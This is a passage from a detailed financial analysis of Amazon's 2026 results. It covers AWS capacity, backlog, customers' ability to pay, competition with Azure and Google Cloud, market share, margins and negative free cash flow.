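On a podcast released six days before the results, he said AWS had already sold its capacity for 2026, most of 2027 and "a good chunk" of 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Large AWS Capacity Blocks Are Sold Out for 2026* (2026). On the earnings call, he said Amazon had planned its capital spending for the next eight to ten quarters and could see large deals reaching into 2029, CRN reported. These deals are for hundreds of megawatts or whole gigawatts, and Amazon is holding back "a fair bit of capacity"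 from them, which should keep AWS from depending even more on a few buyers.

A company that has already sold most of next year's capacity can forecast next year's sales better than most companies can. The accuracy of its forecast then depends mainly on whether construction finishes on time. If all the growth that AWS needs in 2027 arrived one quarter late, its sales that year would be about $226 billion, and it would grow 29% instead of 40%. If only a third of the growth were late, AWS would grow about 36%, which is still below its forecast.

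Delays are a real possibility because Amazon relies partly on landlords. Sean (2026) reports in *Leases Not Yet Commenced* that Amazon had signed $165 billion of leases that had not yet started, and that such leases totaled about $1.3 trillion across Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Oracle. The five companies compete for many of the same builders, transformers and grid connections. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the AI chips it rents from others were arriving late.

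#### Power and chips

AWS's plan to double its power capacity by the end of 2027 is consistent with growth of about 40% that year. To keep power growing at 40% in 2028, AWS would have to add 60% more capacity that year than its annual average for 2026 and 2027. More efficient chips would reduce that need, but customers will expect AWS to pass on some of the improvement as lower prices.

Amazon designs its own chips, which gives it a source of supply besides Nvidia. Customers' commitments to use Trainium and Graviton have each grown more than 20-fold in a year, according to 鲍's translation. Amazon still depends on other companies to manufacture the chips and supply memory. In July, it raised its 2026 spending forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion because of higher component prices, especially for memory, so most of the extra $20 billion bought no extra capacity.

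Rising costs also make long contracts riskier for AWS. According to StatementDog's summary of the July call, AWS allows for cost changes when it prices long contracts, and new ones will reflect more expensive components. This protects AWS on future contracts, but its protection on existing ones depends on price terms that Amazon has not published.

### Whether the customers can pay

Anthropic can probably pay what it owes over the next year. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, Sean reports, and $69.8 billion of its commitments to all suppliers come due in the twelve months after September. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion.

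The later years are much harder to judge. Anthropic has signed contracts for $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure, about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Its revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, but its computing costs grew 77% and reached 58% of revenue. At those rates, computing would use up all of Anthropic's revenue in about three quarters. Neither rate is likely to last that long, and some of the spending pays for training future models. Even so, Anthropic has to keep growing very fast to pay for what it has ordered.

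Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic must pay for its computing for years, while its own customers can leave at any time. If they did, AWS's contract would still entitle it to the full minimum payment. But enforcing the contract might be unwise if the bill threatened to bankrupt Anthropic, in which Amazon owns a large stake. Amazon would have good reason to accept less money or a longer payment schedule, and its stake would probably be losing value at the same time.

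Another objection is that Amazon gives these customers some of the money they spend at AWS. Amazon announced its April investment in Anthropic together with Anthropic's promise to spend more than $100 billion at AWS. In 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic and $50 billion in OpenAI, for a total of up to $75 billion. The two companies have committed to spending $248 billion at AWS, so Amazon's own money could pay for up to 30% of those commitments.

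The other 70% or more has to come from the two companies' customers, lenders and other investors. The Decoder argues that such an arrangement works in the long run only if AI revenue keeps pace with the spending. That seems right, and it applies to the whole backlog from AI companies, whoever finances them. Amazon's investments mostly help OpenAI and Anthropic pay for capacity before they earn enough to pay for it themselves.

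### A trillion dollars of revenue

In July, Jassy said AWS had the potential to reach $1 trillion in annual revenue. In October, he said he expected it to pass that figure within five to ten years. The written announcement said only that Amazon "may have" two businesses of that size by then.

To reach $1 trillion in annual sales in five years, by 2031, AWS would have to grow 43% a year from $344 billion in 2028. That is faster than the 40% Amazon forecasts for 2027 and 2028, and AWS would have to add about $300 billion of sales in the final year alone, more than it expects to sell in all of 2027. Reaching $1 trillion by 2033 would take growth of 24% a year. Reaching it in ten years, by 2036, would take 14% a year, slower than AWS has grown in any quarter since the start of 2025.

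Jassy argues that the 85% share of IT spending outside the cloud "is going to flip in the next 10 to 20 years" (Fortune, 2026). If the cloud's share rose from 15% to 85% while total IT spending stayed flat and AWS kept its share of the cloud market, AWS's sales would grow 5.7-fold, from $176 billion to about $1 trillion. AWS would reach that level in 2036 if the change took ten years. If it took twenty, at a steady growth rate, AWS's sales in 2036 would be about $420 billion.

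The calculation probably overstates what migration alone can do. Jassy also argues that companies save money by moving to the cloud, so each dollar they now spend on their own computers would become less than a dollar of cloud revenue. And some of AWS's current sales come from AI laboratories, whose spending did not move from older data centers and won't grow just because other companies spend more on the cloud. AWS therefore needs either a quick migration or a lot of new AI spending to reach $1 trillion by 2036, and almost certainly needs both to reach it by 2031.

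## AWS compared with Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud

AWS's sales rose 39% in the third quarter of 2026, less than those of its two main rivals, Microsoft Azure (48%) and Google Cloud (103%). In dollars, AWS added more revenue than Azure but less than Google Cloud, whose larger increase may be due to Google's chip sales. AWS is losing market share, mostly to Google and newer companies, but more slowly than the growth rates suggest.

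### Growth in percentages and in dollars

*AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) gives revenue for both years. The last column of the table is the difference between the two.

| | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Growth | Revenue added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $33.0 billion | $46.0 billion | 39% | $13.0 billion |
| Azure | $22.4 billion | $33.2 billion | 48% | $10.8 billion |
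| Google Cloud | $15.2 billion | $30.7 billion | 103% | $15.5 billion |

Google Cloud started with less than half of AWS's revenue but added $2.5 billion more than AWS did, which cut AWS's quarterly revenue lead over Google from $17.8 billion to $15.3 billion. AWS's lead over Azure grew from $10.6 billion to $12.8 billion, even though Azure had the higher growth rate.

If all three companies kept their current growth rates, Google Cloud would overtake AWS in about 13 months and Azure would in a little over five years. If they instead kept adding the same number of dollars each year, Google would need about six years and Azure would never catch up. Neither projection is a good forecast. The first is weak because Google Cloud's 103% growth becomes harder to repeat as its revenue grows, and the second because all three companies have been adding more dollars each year.

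AWS did worse against its rivals in the most recent quarters than over the year as a whole. Azure's quarterly revenue was $29.42 billion in the June quarter (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft finally puts a dollar figure on Azure*) and rose by almost $3.8 billion in the September quarter. AWS's rose by the same amount, but from a much larger base. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue was $20 billion in the first quarter (Capital Brief) and rose by $10.7 billion over the next two quarters, compared with $8.4 billion for AWS.

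### What each company counts

#### Azure

Journalists disagree about whether Microsoft disclosed Azure's revenue. *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) lists it as not disclosed in dollars, but *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) states that Microsoft reported Azure's quarterly revenue for the first time. *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the figure as $33.17 billion, citing the company's earnings report.

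Microsoft's statements support Bishop and Xinhua. In September, chief executive Satya Nadella promised investors "full transparency of quarterly revenue" for its main businesses, including Azure, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Announces Major Overhaul of its Financial Reporting*. Microsoft's filing that day also gave Azure's revenue for each quarter of the previous two years, 华尔街见闻 reports. Sean's error is understandable because the business highlights in Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release give only Azure's 48% growth. The often-quoted run rate of $133 billion comes from annualizing the same $33.17 billion.

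Microsoft narrowed the definition of Azure at the same time. Constantin reports that the company removed GitHub's cloud services, other cloud services for developers, the Security Copilot assistant, and healthcare products. The new definition covers mostly computing that customers pay for by usage, which makes Azure more like AWS.

Microsoft restated its past figures, according to eWeek's *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed*, so the new definition does not distort the 48%. Comparisons with figures published before the change are less reliable. 华尔街见闻 puts Azure's growth for the year to June 2026 at about 33%, but it compares "over $100 billion" with a $75 billion figure that predates the change. In the last quarter of that year, Azure grew 42% on the new definition.

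#### Google Cloud

Google Cloud's $30.7 billion covers more kinds of products than the AWS and Azure figures. Sean notes that it includes Workspace, Google's email and office software, and sales of systems built around the TPU, Google's AI chip. Microsoft sells similar office software but counts it outside Azure. Amazon has no large equivalent to Workspace, and it does not plan to sell its Trainium chips for use outside AWS until late 2027.

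Workspace makes Google Cloud larger but probably slows its percentage growth, since office software is an established business; Microsoft's commercial version grew 17%. Sales of TPU systems raise both Google Cloud's total and its growth rate, especially because Google records the full price of each system when it is sold.

The comparison with Microsoft depends on which products are counted. Microsoft Cloud, which includes both Azure and online office software, had revenue of $63.9 billion, up 30%. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* lists $49.1 billion for the September quarter of 2025. By that measure, Microsoft grew more slowly than AWS but added more revenue, $14.8 billion.

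Sean's comparison gives no separate figure for sales of TPU systems, but the amount that would change the result can be calculated. If Google sold none in the third quarter of 2025, sales of $2.5 billion in the same quarter of 2026 would account for its entire lead over AWS in added revenue. Sales would have to be $8.2 billion for the rest of Google Cloud to have grown at Azure's rate of 48%, and $9.5 billion for it to have grown at AWS's rate of 39%. TPU sales could therefore plausibly change which company added the most revenue, but they are very unlikely to explain why Google Cloud grew fastest.

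### Market share

Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimates that worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure services was $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 55% from a year earlier. ServerNews reports Synergy's figure for the third quarter of 2025 as $108 billion. The market shares in the table come from *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), and the revenue figures are those shares multiplied by the size of the market.

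| | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 | Implied revenue, Q3 2025 | Implied revenue, Q3 2026 | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 29% | 26% | $31.3 billion | $43.7 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% | $21.6 billion | $31.9 billion | $10.3 billion |
| Google | 13% | 16% | $14.0 billion | $26.9 billion | $12.8 billion |
| All others | 38% | 39% | $41.0 billion | $65.5 billion | $24.5 billion |

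AWS and Google added about the same amount by these estimates. Half a percentage point of the 2026 market is worth $0.8 billion, so the $0.4 billion difference between them could easily come from rounding.

The implied revenue also gives a rough idea of Google's chip sales. Google Cloud reported $1.2 billion more than Synergy's estimate in 2025 and $3.8 billion more in 2026. The difference presumably comes from products other than cloud infrastructure, such as office software and chips sold outright. It grew by $2.6 billion, or between $1.3 billion and $4.1 billion allowing for rounding. Growth in Workspace would explain some of that increase and TPU systems much of the rest. This suggests chip sales of a few billion dollars at most, about enough to erase Google's advantage over AWS, but the evidence is weak because the comparison assumes that Synergy left out the same products in both years.

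#### How AWS sped up and still lost share

A company keeps its market share only if it grows as fast as the market. Its own growth last year doesn't matter:

**New share = old share × (1 + company's growth) ÷ (1 + market's growth)**

By this formula, AWS's market share fell from 29% to 26.1% (29% × 1.393 ÷ 1.55). Its growth rate almost doubled, from 20% to 39%, but the market grew 55%. To keep its 29% share, AWS would have needed sales of about $51.2 billion, $5.2 billion more than it had. The same formula gives Microsoft a share of 19.1%, so Azure also lost share even though it grew 48%.

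The table compares growth over the first three quarters of 2026. The market figures for the first and third quarters come from ServerNews, and those for the second come from *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026). Google Cloud's second-quarter growth comes from *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026).

| Year-over-year growth | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole market | 35% | 43% | 55% |
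| AWS | 28% | 37% | 39% |
| Azure | – | 42% | 48% |
| Google Cloud | 63% | 82% | 103% |

AWS's growth trailed the market's by six or seven percentage points in the first half of the year and by 16 in the third quarter. The gap widened mainly because the market's quarter-over-quarter growth rose from about 11% in the second quarter to 17% in the third. AWS's quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from 12% to 9% over the same period.

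Some of the market's sudden acceleration may come from how Synergy counts spending. Haranas reports that AWS, Microsoft and Google together had 67% of spending in the second quarter, but their third-quarter shares add up to 61%. Those percentages imply that the three companies' combined revenue rose by $6.7 billion between the two quarters. AWS and Azure alone reported an increase of $7.5 billion, so the two combined shares can't be on the same basis. The year-over-year changes in share are more reliable, since Synergy published both years' figures together.

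#### Who gained the share that AWS lost

Google gained three percentage points and Oracle gained one. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI earlier in 2026, entered Synergy's top ten for the first time with 3% of the market, and Anthropic entered with 2%. CoreWeave, a neocloud (a newer company that mainly rents out AI chips), also had 2%.

SpaceX and Anthropic together make up about $8.4 billion of the market. If neither had much revenue of this kind a year earlier, the rest of the market grew about 48%, and AWS held 27.4% of it. In that case, the two companies' revenue accounts for nearly half of AWS's three-point loss of market share, and AWS would have lost the rest even without them.

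Anthropic appears in the ranking alongside AWS but is also one of AWS's largest customers. When a bank pays Anthropic to use Claude, Anthropic may spend some of that money renting AWS computers to run it. Unless Synergy subtracts such payments, it counts the same money twice, as revenue for both Anthropic and AWS. AWS would then appear to lose market share to Anthropic even though Anthropic's growth brings AWS more business.

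Other newcomers compete with AWS more directly. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many of them would struggle to make a profit and that he expected consolidation. AWS could recover some business if weaker companies closed, but a larger rival could also buy them.

### Operating margins

AWS still has a slightly higher operating margin than Google Cloud, but most of the gap has closed in a year. AWS's margin was 38.7% in the third quarter, up from 34.6% a year earlier. Google Cloud's was 36.2%, up from 23.7%, according to Sean. Google Cloud's operating income tripled from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, a larger dollar increase than AWS's, which rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion.

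Google Cloud kept about 48 cents of each additional dollar of revenue as operating income, and AWS kept about 49 cents. The AWS figure would be a few cents lower if severance charges had not reduced its 2025 profit. Google's rapid growth therefore does not obviously come from selling computing cheaply, although the chip systems and Workspace could be raising its margin. The comparison also depends on how much of the cost of developing AI models each company charges to its cloud business.

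Azure's operating margin is unknown. Haranas lists $40.6 billion of operating income for Azure, but explains that the figure covers all of Agents and Infra, the segment in which Microsoft now reports Azure. Azure supplied 43% of that segment's $76.8 billion in revenue. The segment also includes online office software and licenses for server and productivity programs, according to Techzine's *Microsoft will start disclosing Azure revenue*. Its 53% operating margin is therefore not evidence that Azure is more profitable than AWS.

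The nearest published clue to Azure's operating margin is Microsoft Cloud's gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. It fell from 68% in the September quarter of 2025 to 65% in the June quarter of 2026, while Azure was growing faster than the rest of Microsoft Cloud. Azure made up about half of Microsoft Cloud's revenue in the June quarter. If we assume the other half had a gross margin of 80%, Azure's would be about 50%. Its operating margin would be lower, because gross margin excludes the costs of research, sales and administration. These figures are consistent with an operating margin between 30% and 40%, close to those of AWS and Google Cloud, but also with a much lower one.

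### Backlogs

The three companies report backlogs of similar size, but they differ so much in what they count and how soon they expect the revenue that ranking them by total means little. Sean gives the 2026 totals and the timing. Google's 2025 total comes from Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion*.

| | September 2025 | September 2026 | Growth | What it covers | Timing |
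|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $200 billion | $578 billion | 189% | Mostly AWS | 6.1 years left on average |
| Microsoft | $392 billion | $677 billion | 73% | All commercial business, including part of LinkedIn | 2.3 years on average |
| Google Cloud | $155 billion | $560.8 billion | 262% | Google Cloud | Just over 55% due within 24 months |

Microsoft's total backlog is the least useful for judging its cloud. It includes three-year renewals of office software as well as reservations of AI chips, and Microsoft does not disclose Azure's share. The total jumped by $233 billion in the last quarter of 2025, then barely changed in the first quarter of 2026. Such an abrupt rise probably came from one or a few huge contracts.

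Google's backlog should turn into revenue much sooner than Amazon's. A little over 55% of Google's $560.8 billion backlog, or about $310 billion, should become revenue within two years. That averages $155 billion a year, a quarter more than Google Cloud's current run rate of $123 billion. Google could grow substantially from contracts it has already signed if it finishes the necessary data centers and its customers can pay. AWS's backlog would cover only about half of its run rate if spread evenly, and its shorter contracts probably don't raise that share to Google's level.

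However, AWS has recently been signing more business than Azure or Google Cloud. Between the end of March and the end of September, Amazon's backlog rose by $214 billion, Google's by about $100 billion and Microsoft's by $50 billion. At least $110 billion of Amazon's increase came from Anthropic's ten-year contract. Without it, Amazon's backlog would still have grown about as much as Google's, which suggests that large customers are not abandoning AWS.

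### Whether AWS is falling behind in AI

AWS's size only partly explains why it is growing more slowly than Azure and Google Cloud. As its defenders point out, a business with $46 billion of quarterly revenue must add more sales than a smaller one to grow by the same percentage. But in the third quarter of 2025, when AWS had sales of $33.0 billion, almost exactly what Azure had a year later, it was growing 20%. Azure is growing 48% at that size, and Google Cloud, which is only slightly smaller, is growing 103%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AWS because demand for AI was weaker in 2025, but the market was already growing faster than AWS then.

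AWS's mix of business is a better defense. AI supplied only about 15% of its sales in the second quarter of 2026, and the rest grows more slowly. Suppose that at every company AI revenue grows 150% a year and other cloud revenue grows 20%. A company that starts with 10% of its revenue from AI will grow 33%, and a company that starts with 50% will grow 85%, even though each business grows at the same rate at both companies. If Azure and Google Cloud started the year with a larger proportion of AI revenue, they could grow faster than AWS without currently winning AI customers at a higher rate.

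But this defense partly supports the criticism, because AI's small share of revenue at a company as large as AWS may mean that rivals won more of the early AI business. It also doesn't fully describe Google, whose cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, attributed the quarter's growth to both AI and core cloud services. AWS's core services may be growing well, but its rivals compete in that market as well as in AI.

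Capacity shortages make the growth rates harder to interpret. Sean reports that all three companies say they can't add capacity as fast as customers sign up for it. eWeek reports that demand for Azure still exceeded supply in June, even after Microsoft added 31 data centers and another gigawatt of capacity in one quarter. When all three are sold out, growth partly reflects how quickly each one can open data centers. If a customer chooses Google because AWS has no chips available, that doesn't show that Google is better, but AWS still loses the sale, and the customer may later keep its data and other programs at Google too.

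Good evidence suggests that AWS is losing market share, and that its loss to Google does not just reflect comparisons of percentage growth. The evidence that AWS is behind in AI is much weaker. Testing that would require AI revenue figures from all three companies that use the same definition, ideally excluding outright chip sales and showing revenue from AI laboratories separately.

AWS could keep losing share even if it meets its forecast. If it grew 40% a year while the market kept growing 55%, its share would fall from 26% to about 21% by late 2028. To keep 26%, AWS would need the market's growth to slow to 40% too, or it would have to grow much faster than forecast.

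## Free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion

Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September 30, 2026, because its spending on data centers and equipment grew much faster than the cash its business produced. About $33.5 billion of that outflow came in the third quarter. Only the depreciation on these assets is deducted from operating income, so the operating margin could still reach a record.

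### The formula

Amazon's formula is:

**Free cash flow = operating cash flow − net purchases of property and equipment**

Net purchases are purchases minus sale proceeds and incentives, such as rebates from equipment suppliers. Amazon reported that they rose by $94.8 billion from $115.9 billion a year earlier, which brings them to $210.7 billion.

| Twelve months to September 30 | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
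|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $130.7 billion | $168.3 billion | +$37.6 billion |
| Net purchases | $115.9 billion | $210.7 billion | +$94.8 billion |
| Free cash flow | $14.8 billion | −$42.4 billion | −$57.2 billion |

Amazon spent $1.25 on property and equipment for every dollar of operating cash flow, up from 89 cents a year earlier. Free cash flow turned negative because net purchases of property and equipment grew 82%, while operating cash flow grew 29%.

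### The third quarter alone

Each new twelve-month total adds one quarter and drops the same quarter of the previous year. The third quarter's own free cash flow is therefore the new total, minus the total three months earlier, plus the quarter that dropped out. Amazon reported minus $7.6 billion for the twelve months to June 2026, and the cash flow statement that Amazon published a year earlier gives $1.3 billion for the third quarter of 2025:

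**−42.4 − (−7.6) + 1.3 = −33.5**

The same method gives operating cash flow of $42.4 billion and net purchases of $75.9 billion for the quarter. The operating cash flow figure matches the twelve-month outflow only by coincidence. 鲍 also reports capital spending of $75.9 billion for the quarter. Wheatley's figure of $77.3 billion probably doesn't subtract about $1.4 billion of sale proceeds and incentives. For the second quarter, the method gives minus $7.689 billion, which exactly matches Amazon's cash flow statement.

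| | Operating cash flow | Net purchases | Free cash flow in the quarter | Free cash flow over twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $35.5 billion | $34.2 billion | $1.3 billion | $14.8 billion |
| Q4 2025 | $54.5 billion | $38.5 billion | $16.0 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $26.0 billion | $43.2 billion | −$17.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $45.4 billion | $53.1 billion | −$7.7 billion | −$7.6 billion |
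| Q3 2026 | $42.4 billion | $75.9 billion | −$33.5 billion | −$42.4 billion |

Operating cash flow grew only 19% year over year in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 40% in the second quarter. Prime Day probably explains most of the difference. Shoppers pay Amazon almost at once, but Amazon pays its suppliers weeks later. Because the 2026 sale took place in the last week of June, the customers' money arrived in the second quarter and many of the suppliers' bills came due in the third. Over the two quarters combined, operating cash flow grew 29%, the same as over the full twelve months.

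The next twelve-month figure will no longer include the fourth quarter of 2025, when free cash flow was $16.0 billion, so Amazon needs the same amount in the fourth quarter of 2026 to keep the annual outflow at $42.4 billion. If it spends $220 billion in 2026 as planned, about $48 billion of that remains for the fourth quarter, and it would need operating cash flow of $64 billion, 17% more than a year earlier. That seems achievable, so the annual outflow may barely change even though fourth-quarter free cash flow is likely to be positive.

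### What goes into operating cash flow

Operating cash flow starts with net income and removes items that did not bring in or use cash during the period. It then adjusts for the time between recording a sale or cost and receiving or paying the cash. Amazon's most recent full statement covers the twelve months to June.

| Twelve months to June 30 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Net income | $70.6 billion | $135.3 billion |
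| Investment gains and similar items | −$4.7 billion | −$79.8 billion |
| Depreciation and amortization | +$58.6 billion | +$75.2 billion |
| Employees' pay in shares | +$20.6 billion | +$19.3 billion |
| Deferred income tax | −$2.4 billion | +$41.4 billion |
| Timing of bills and other changes | −$21.5 billion | −$30.0 billion |
| Operating cash flow | $121.1 billion | $161.4 billion |

Depreciation appears as an addition, but it does not bring in any money. Amazon subtracted it when calculating net income and adds it back here because it spent the cash when it bought the equipment.

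The largest change apart from the investment gains is in deferred tax, which is not due yet. At a 25% tax rate, the investment gains account for about $20 billion of the $41.4 billion. Much of the rest probably comes from a 2025 US tax law that lets companies immediately deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment and domestic research. Amazon paid $6.6 billion in cash income tax over the twelve months, down from $11.8 billion, although its operating income rose 23%.

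Heavy equipment purchases lower Amazon's tax bill, which raises its operating cash flow. If Amazon cut this spending sharply, its tax bill would rise, so free cash flow would improve by less than the amount of the cut.

Growth in receivables, which are mostly money that customers and suppliers owe Amazon, reduced cash flow by $21.4 billion, compared with $4.6 billion a year earlier. Some of this is normal for a growing cloud business, because large companies usually pay after they receive a service, while shoppers pay when they order.

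### How profits can rise while cash flows out

Suppose Amazon buys $100 billion of servers that last five years, and customers pay $35 billion a year to use them, after electricity and other running costs. Ignoring tax, the results would be:

| | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 5 | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from customers, after running costs | $35 billion | $35 billion | $175 billion |
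| Payment for the servers | −$100 billion | – | −$100 billion |
| **Free cash flow** | **−$65 billion** | **$35 billion** | **$75 billion** |
| Depreciation | −$20 billion | −$20 billion | −$100 billion |
| **Operating income** | **$15 billion** | **$15 billion** | **$75 billion** |

The servers earn $75 billion over their lives by either measure, but free cash flow includes their whole cost in the first year. A company that made this purchase only once would have one bad year for cash and then four good ones.

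Amazon keeps buying more each year, which postpones positive free cash flow. If it bought $100 billion of servers in the first year, $150 billion in the second and $225 billion in the third, all on the same terms, its operating income would rise from $15 billion to $38 billion and then $71 billion. Free cash flow would be minus $65 billion, minus $63 billion and minus $59 billion, so the business would still need about $60 billion a year from other sources even as its profit grew.

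A bad investment can look similar at first. If customers paid only $15 billion a year for the servers, first-year free cash flow would be minus $85 billion, and Amazon would lose $25 billion over the five years. Amazon's free cash flow is negative because the company is spending heavily, and that alone doesn't show whether the spending is wise.

### Amazon's depreciation

Depreciation and amortization was $20.0 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 31% from a year earlier, and $75.2 billion over the twelve months to June. Both figures also include the cost of video, music and some leased assets, so depreciation of property and equipment alone is lower.

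Depreciation can be roughly estimated from the balance sheet. Amazon added about $119 billion of property and equipment in the first half of 2026, including equipment it had received but not yet paid for. The recorded value of its property and equipment rose by only $89 billion, from $357 billion to $446 billion. The $30 billion difference should be mostly depreciation. Amazon's net purchases in the same six months were $96 billion, more than three times as much.

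The gap means that much of the recent spending has yet to reduce operating income, partly because companies start to depreciate a building or server only when it is ready for use. If two-thirds of the $210.7 billion went on servers that last five years, and the rest on buildings and heavy equipment that last twenty years on average, the year's purchases would eventually add about $32 billion a year to depreciation, or 30% of the $104.4 billion of operating income that Amazon earned over the same twelve months. The split between servers and buildings is an assumption, and some of the depreciation has already begun.

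Depreciation has already started to weigh on the operating margin. Depreciation and amortization rose from 9.1% of sales in the second quarter of 2025 to 10.0% a year later, but the margin still rose because other costs fell by more as a share of sales.

#### How long a server lasts

Annual depreciation depends on Amazon's own estimate of each asset's useful life. A longer estimate raises profit in the early years, even though the equipment and its price are the same.

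Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* describe three recent changes to how long the company expects its equipment to last. In January 2024 Amazon raised its estimate for servers from five years to six. A year later it cut the estimate for some servers and networking equipment back to five years, because technology was developing faster, particularly in AI. At the same time, it raised the estimate for heavy equipment, such as the machinery that supports data centers and warehouses, from ten years to between ten and thirteen.

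The shorter server lives added $1.4 billion to depreciation in 2025 and reduced net income by $1.0 billion, or 10 cents per share. Most of the effect was in AWS, where $1.4 billion equaled about one percentage point of margin.

A similar change would cost much more now. On the assumption that Amazon bought about $140 billion of servers in the past year, annual depreciation on them would be:

| Estimated life | Annual depreciation | Effect on operating income, compared with five years |
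|---|---|---|
| Six years | $23 billion | +$5 billion |
| Five years | $28 billion | – |
| Four years | $35 billion | −$7 billion |
| Three years | $47 billion | −$19 billion |

A four-year useful life would reduce annual operating income by $7 billion on one year's purchases alone. Most of that reduction would fall on AWS, which had operating income of about $61 billion over the twelve months.

Older servers would add to the cost, because Amazon would have to spread their remaining value over less time. A $1,000 server with a six-year life costs $167 a year in depreciation, which leaves $667 after two years. If Amazon then shortens the server's life to five years, it must depreciate that $667 over three years instead of four, and the annual cost rises by a third, to $222.

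None of these estimates affects free cash flow, because Amazon has already paid for the servers and tax law has its own depreciation rules. Free cash flow is worth watching alongside profit because a company can't improve it by assuming that its chips will last longer. The estimate of five or six years may still be reasonable. Prices for short-term use of an older generation of Trainium rose in 2026, which would be odd if AI chips became worthless within three years. But prices during a shortage are weak evidence of what a five-year-old chip will earn when supply catches up.

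### An outflow is not a loss

Amazon made a profit over those twelve months. Its operating income was $104.4 billion and its net income was $134.8 billion, although a large part of the net income came from investment gains. D'Innocenzio calls the $42.4 billion a "free cash flow loss", which could wrongly suggest that Amazon lost money.

Amazon's cash balance did not fall by $42.4 billion, because free cash flow leaves out borrowing, debt repayments, and purchases and sales of investments. In the twelve months to June 2026, free cash flow was minus $7.6 billion, but Amazon's cash rose by $19.5 billion, to $80.9 billion, mainly because it borrowed. In the second quarter, free cash flow was minus $7.7 billion and cash fell by $23.8 billion, because Amazon also spent $24.4 billion on acquisitions and stakes in private companies.

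Amazon's cash balance also excludes most of its marketable securities, such as bonds that it can sell quickly. With those included, the total was $123.0 billion at the end of December 2025 and unchanged at the end of June 2026, despite a free cash outflow of $24.9 billion in between.

### What the measure leaves out

Free cash flow covers only some of the ways Amazon pays for its growth. The table shows the main items that free cash flow excludes, using Amazon's latest detailed statement.

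| Twelve months to June 30 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisitions and stakes in private companies | $4.8 billion | $42.0 billion |
| Equipment received but not yet paid for (increase) | $5.4 billion | $29.3 billion |
| Assets acquired under operating leases | $16.7 billion | $24.9 billion |
| Property and equipment acquired under finance leases | $1.6 billion | $4.0 billion |

Amazon spent most of the $42.0 billion in the first half of 2026, when it bought stock in OpenAI and Anthropic. Subtracting the full amount from free cash flow would increase the outflow from $7.6 billion to $49.6 billion. Whether to subtract it depends on what the figure is meant to measure. Amazon could sell its Anthropic shares, and it doesn't need them to run a data center. But both companies are large AWS customers, so at least some of this spending supports the cloud business.

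If Amazon had paid for all its equipment as it arrived, free cash flow for the twelve months to June would have been about minus $37 billion. Some of the unpaid bills probably came due in the third quarter and contributed to the jump in net purchases from $53.1 billion to $75.9 billion. So the fall in annual free cash flow from minus $7.6 billion to minus $42.4 billion was probably less sudden than it looks. But if unpaid bills rose again in the third quarter, paying for equipment on arrival would have pushed free cash flow below minus $42.4 billion.

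#### Leases

Leases make free cash flow harder to compare between companies. A company that builds a data center for $10 billion reports the outflow during construction, while one that rents the same building under an operating lease reports only its rent payments as it makes them, within operating cash flow. Amazon paid $15.5 billion for operating leases in the twelve months to June.

A finance lease is closer to buying on credit, because it generally gives the tenant use of an asset for most of its useful life. Amazon reports the repayments as financing, so only the interest reduces free cash flow. The repayments came to only $1.6 billion over the twelve months. Amazon's leases are so far too small to change the overall picture, but the $165 billion of leases that Sean reports had not yet started could.

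#### Pay in shares

Free cash flow also looks better at companies that pay employees partly in stock, because stock pay uses no cash but reduces existing shareholders' percentage of the company. Amazon's stock pay was $19.3 billion in the twelve months to June. If Amazon had paid that amount in cash, its free cash flow for those twelve months would have been about minus $27 billion, before any tax savings.

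### Earlier negative periods

A single quarter of negative free cash flow is normal for Amazon early in the year, when it pays suppliers for goods it sold during the holidays. Free cash flow was minus $7.2 billion in the first quarter of 2025 and minus $17.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A large outflow in the third quarter is more unusual, since free cash flow was positive in the third quarters of 2024 and 2025.

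Twelve-month figures remove the seasonal pattern, but Amazon's free cash flow has been negative on that basis before. It was minus $9.1 billion in 2021, reached a low of minus $23.5 billion in the twelve months to June 2022, and was minus $11.6 billion for 2022. It had turned positive by June 2023.

The 2026 outflow is nearly twice as large as the one at the 2022 low, but only slightly larger as a share of sales. It was 5.3% of sales in the twelve months to September 2026, compared with 4.8% in the twelve months to June 2022.

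Free cash flow was negative in 2022 and 2026 for different reasons. In the twelve months to June 2022, operating cash flow fell 40%, to $35.6 billion, as costs rose and online shopping slowed after the pandemic. Amazon had also expanded its warehouses faster than it needed to. In 2026 operating cash flow was almost five times as large and still growing, so Amazon could return to positive free cash flow by buying less. It had much less control over the weak operating cash flow of 2022.

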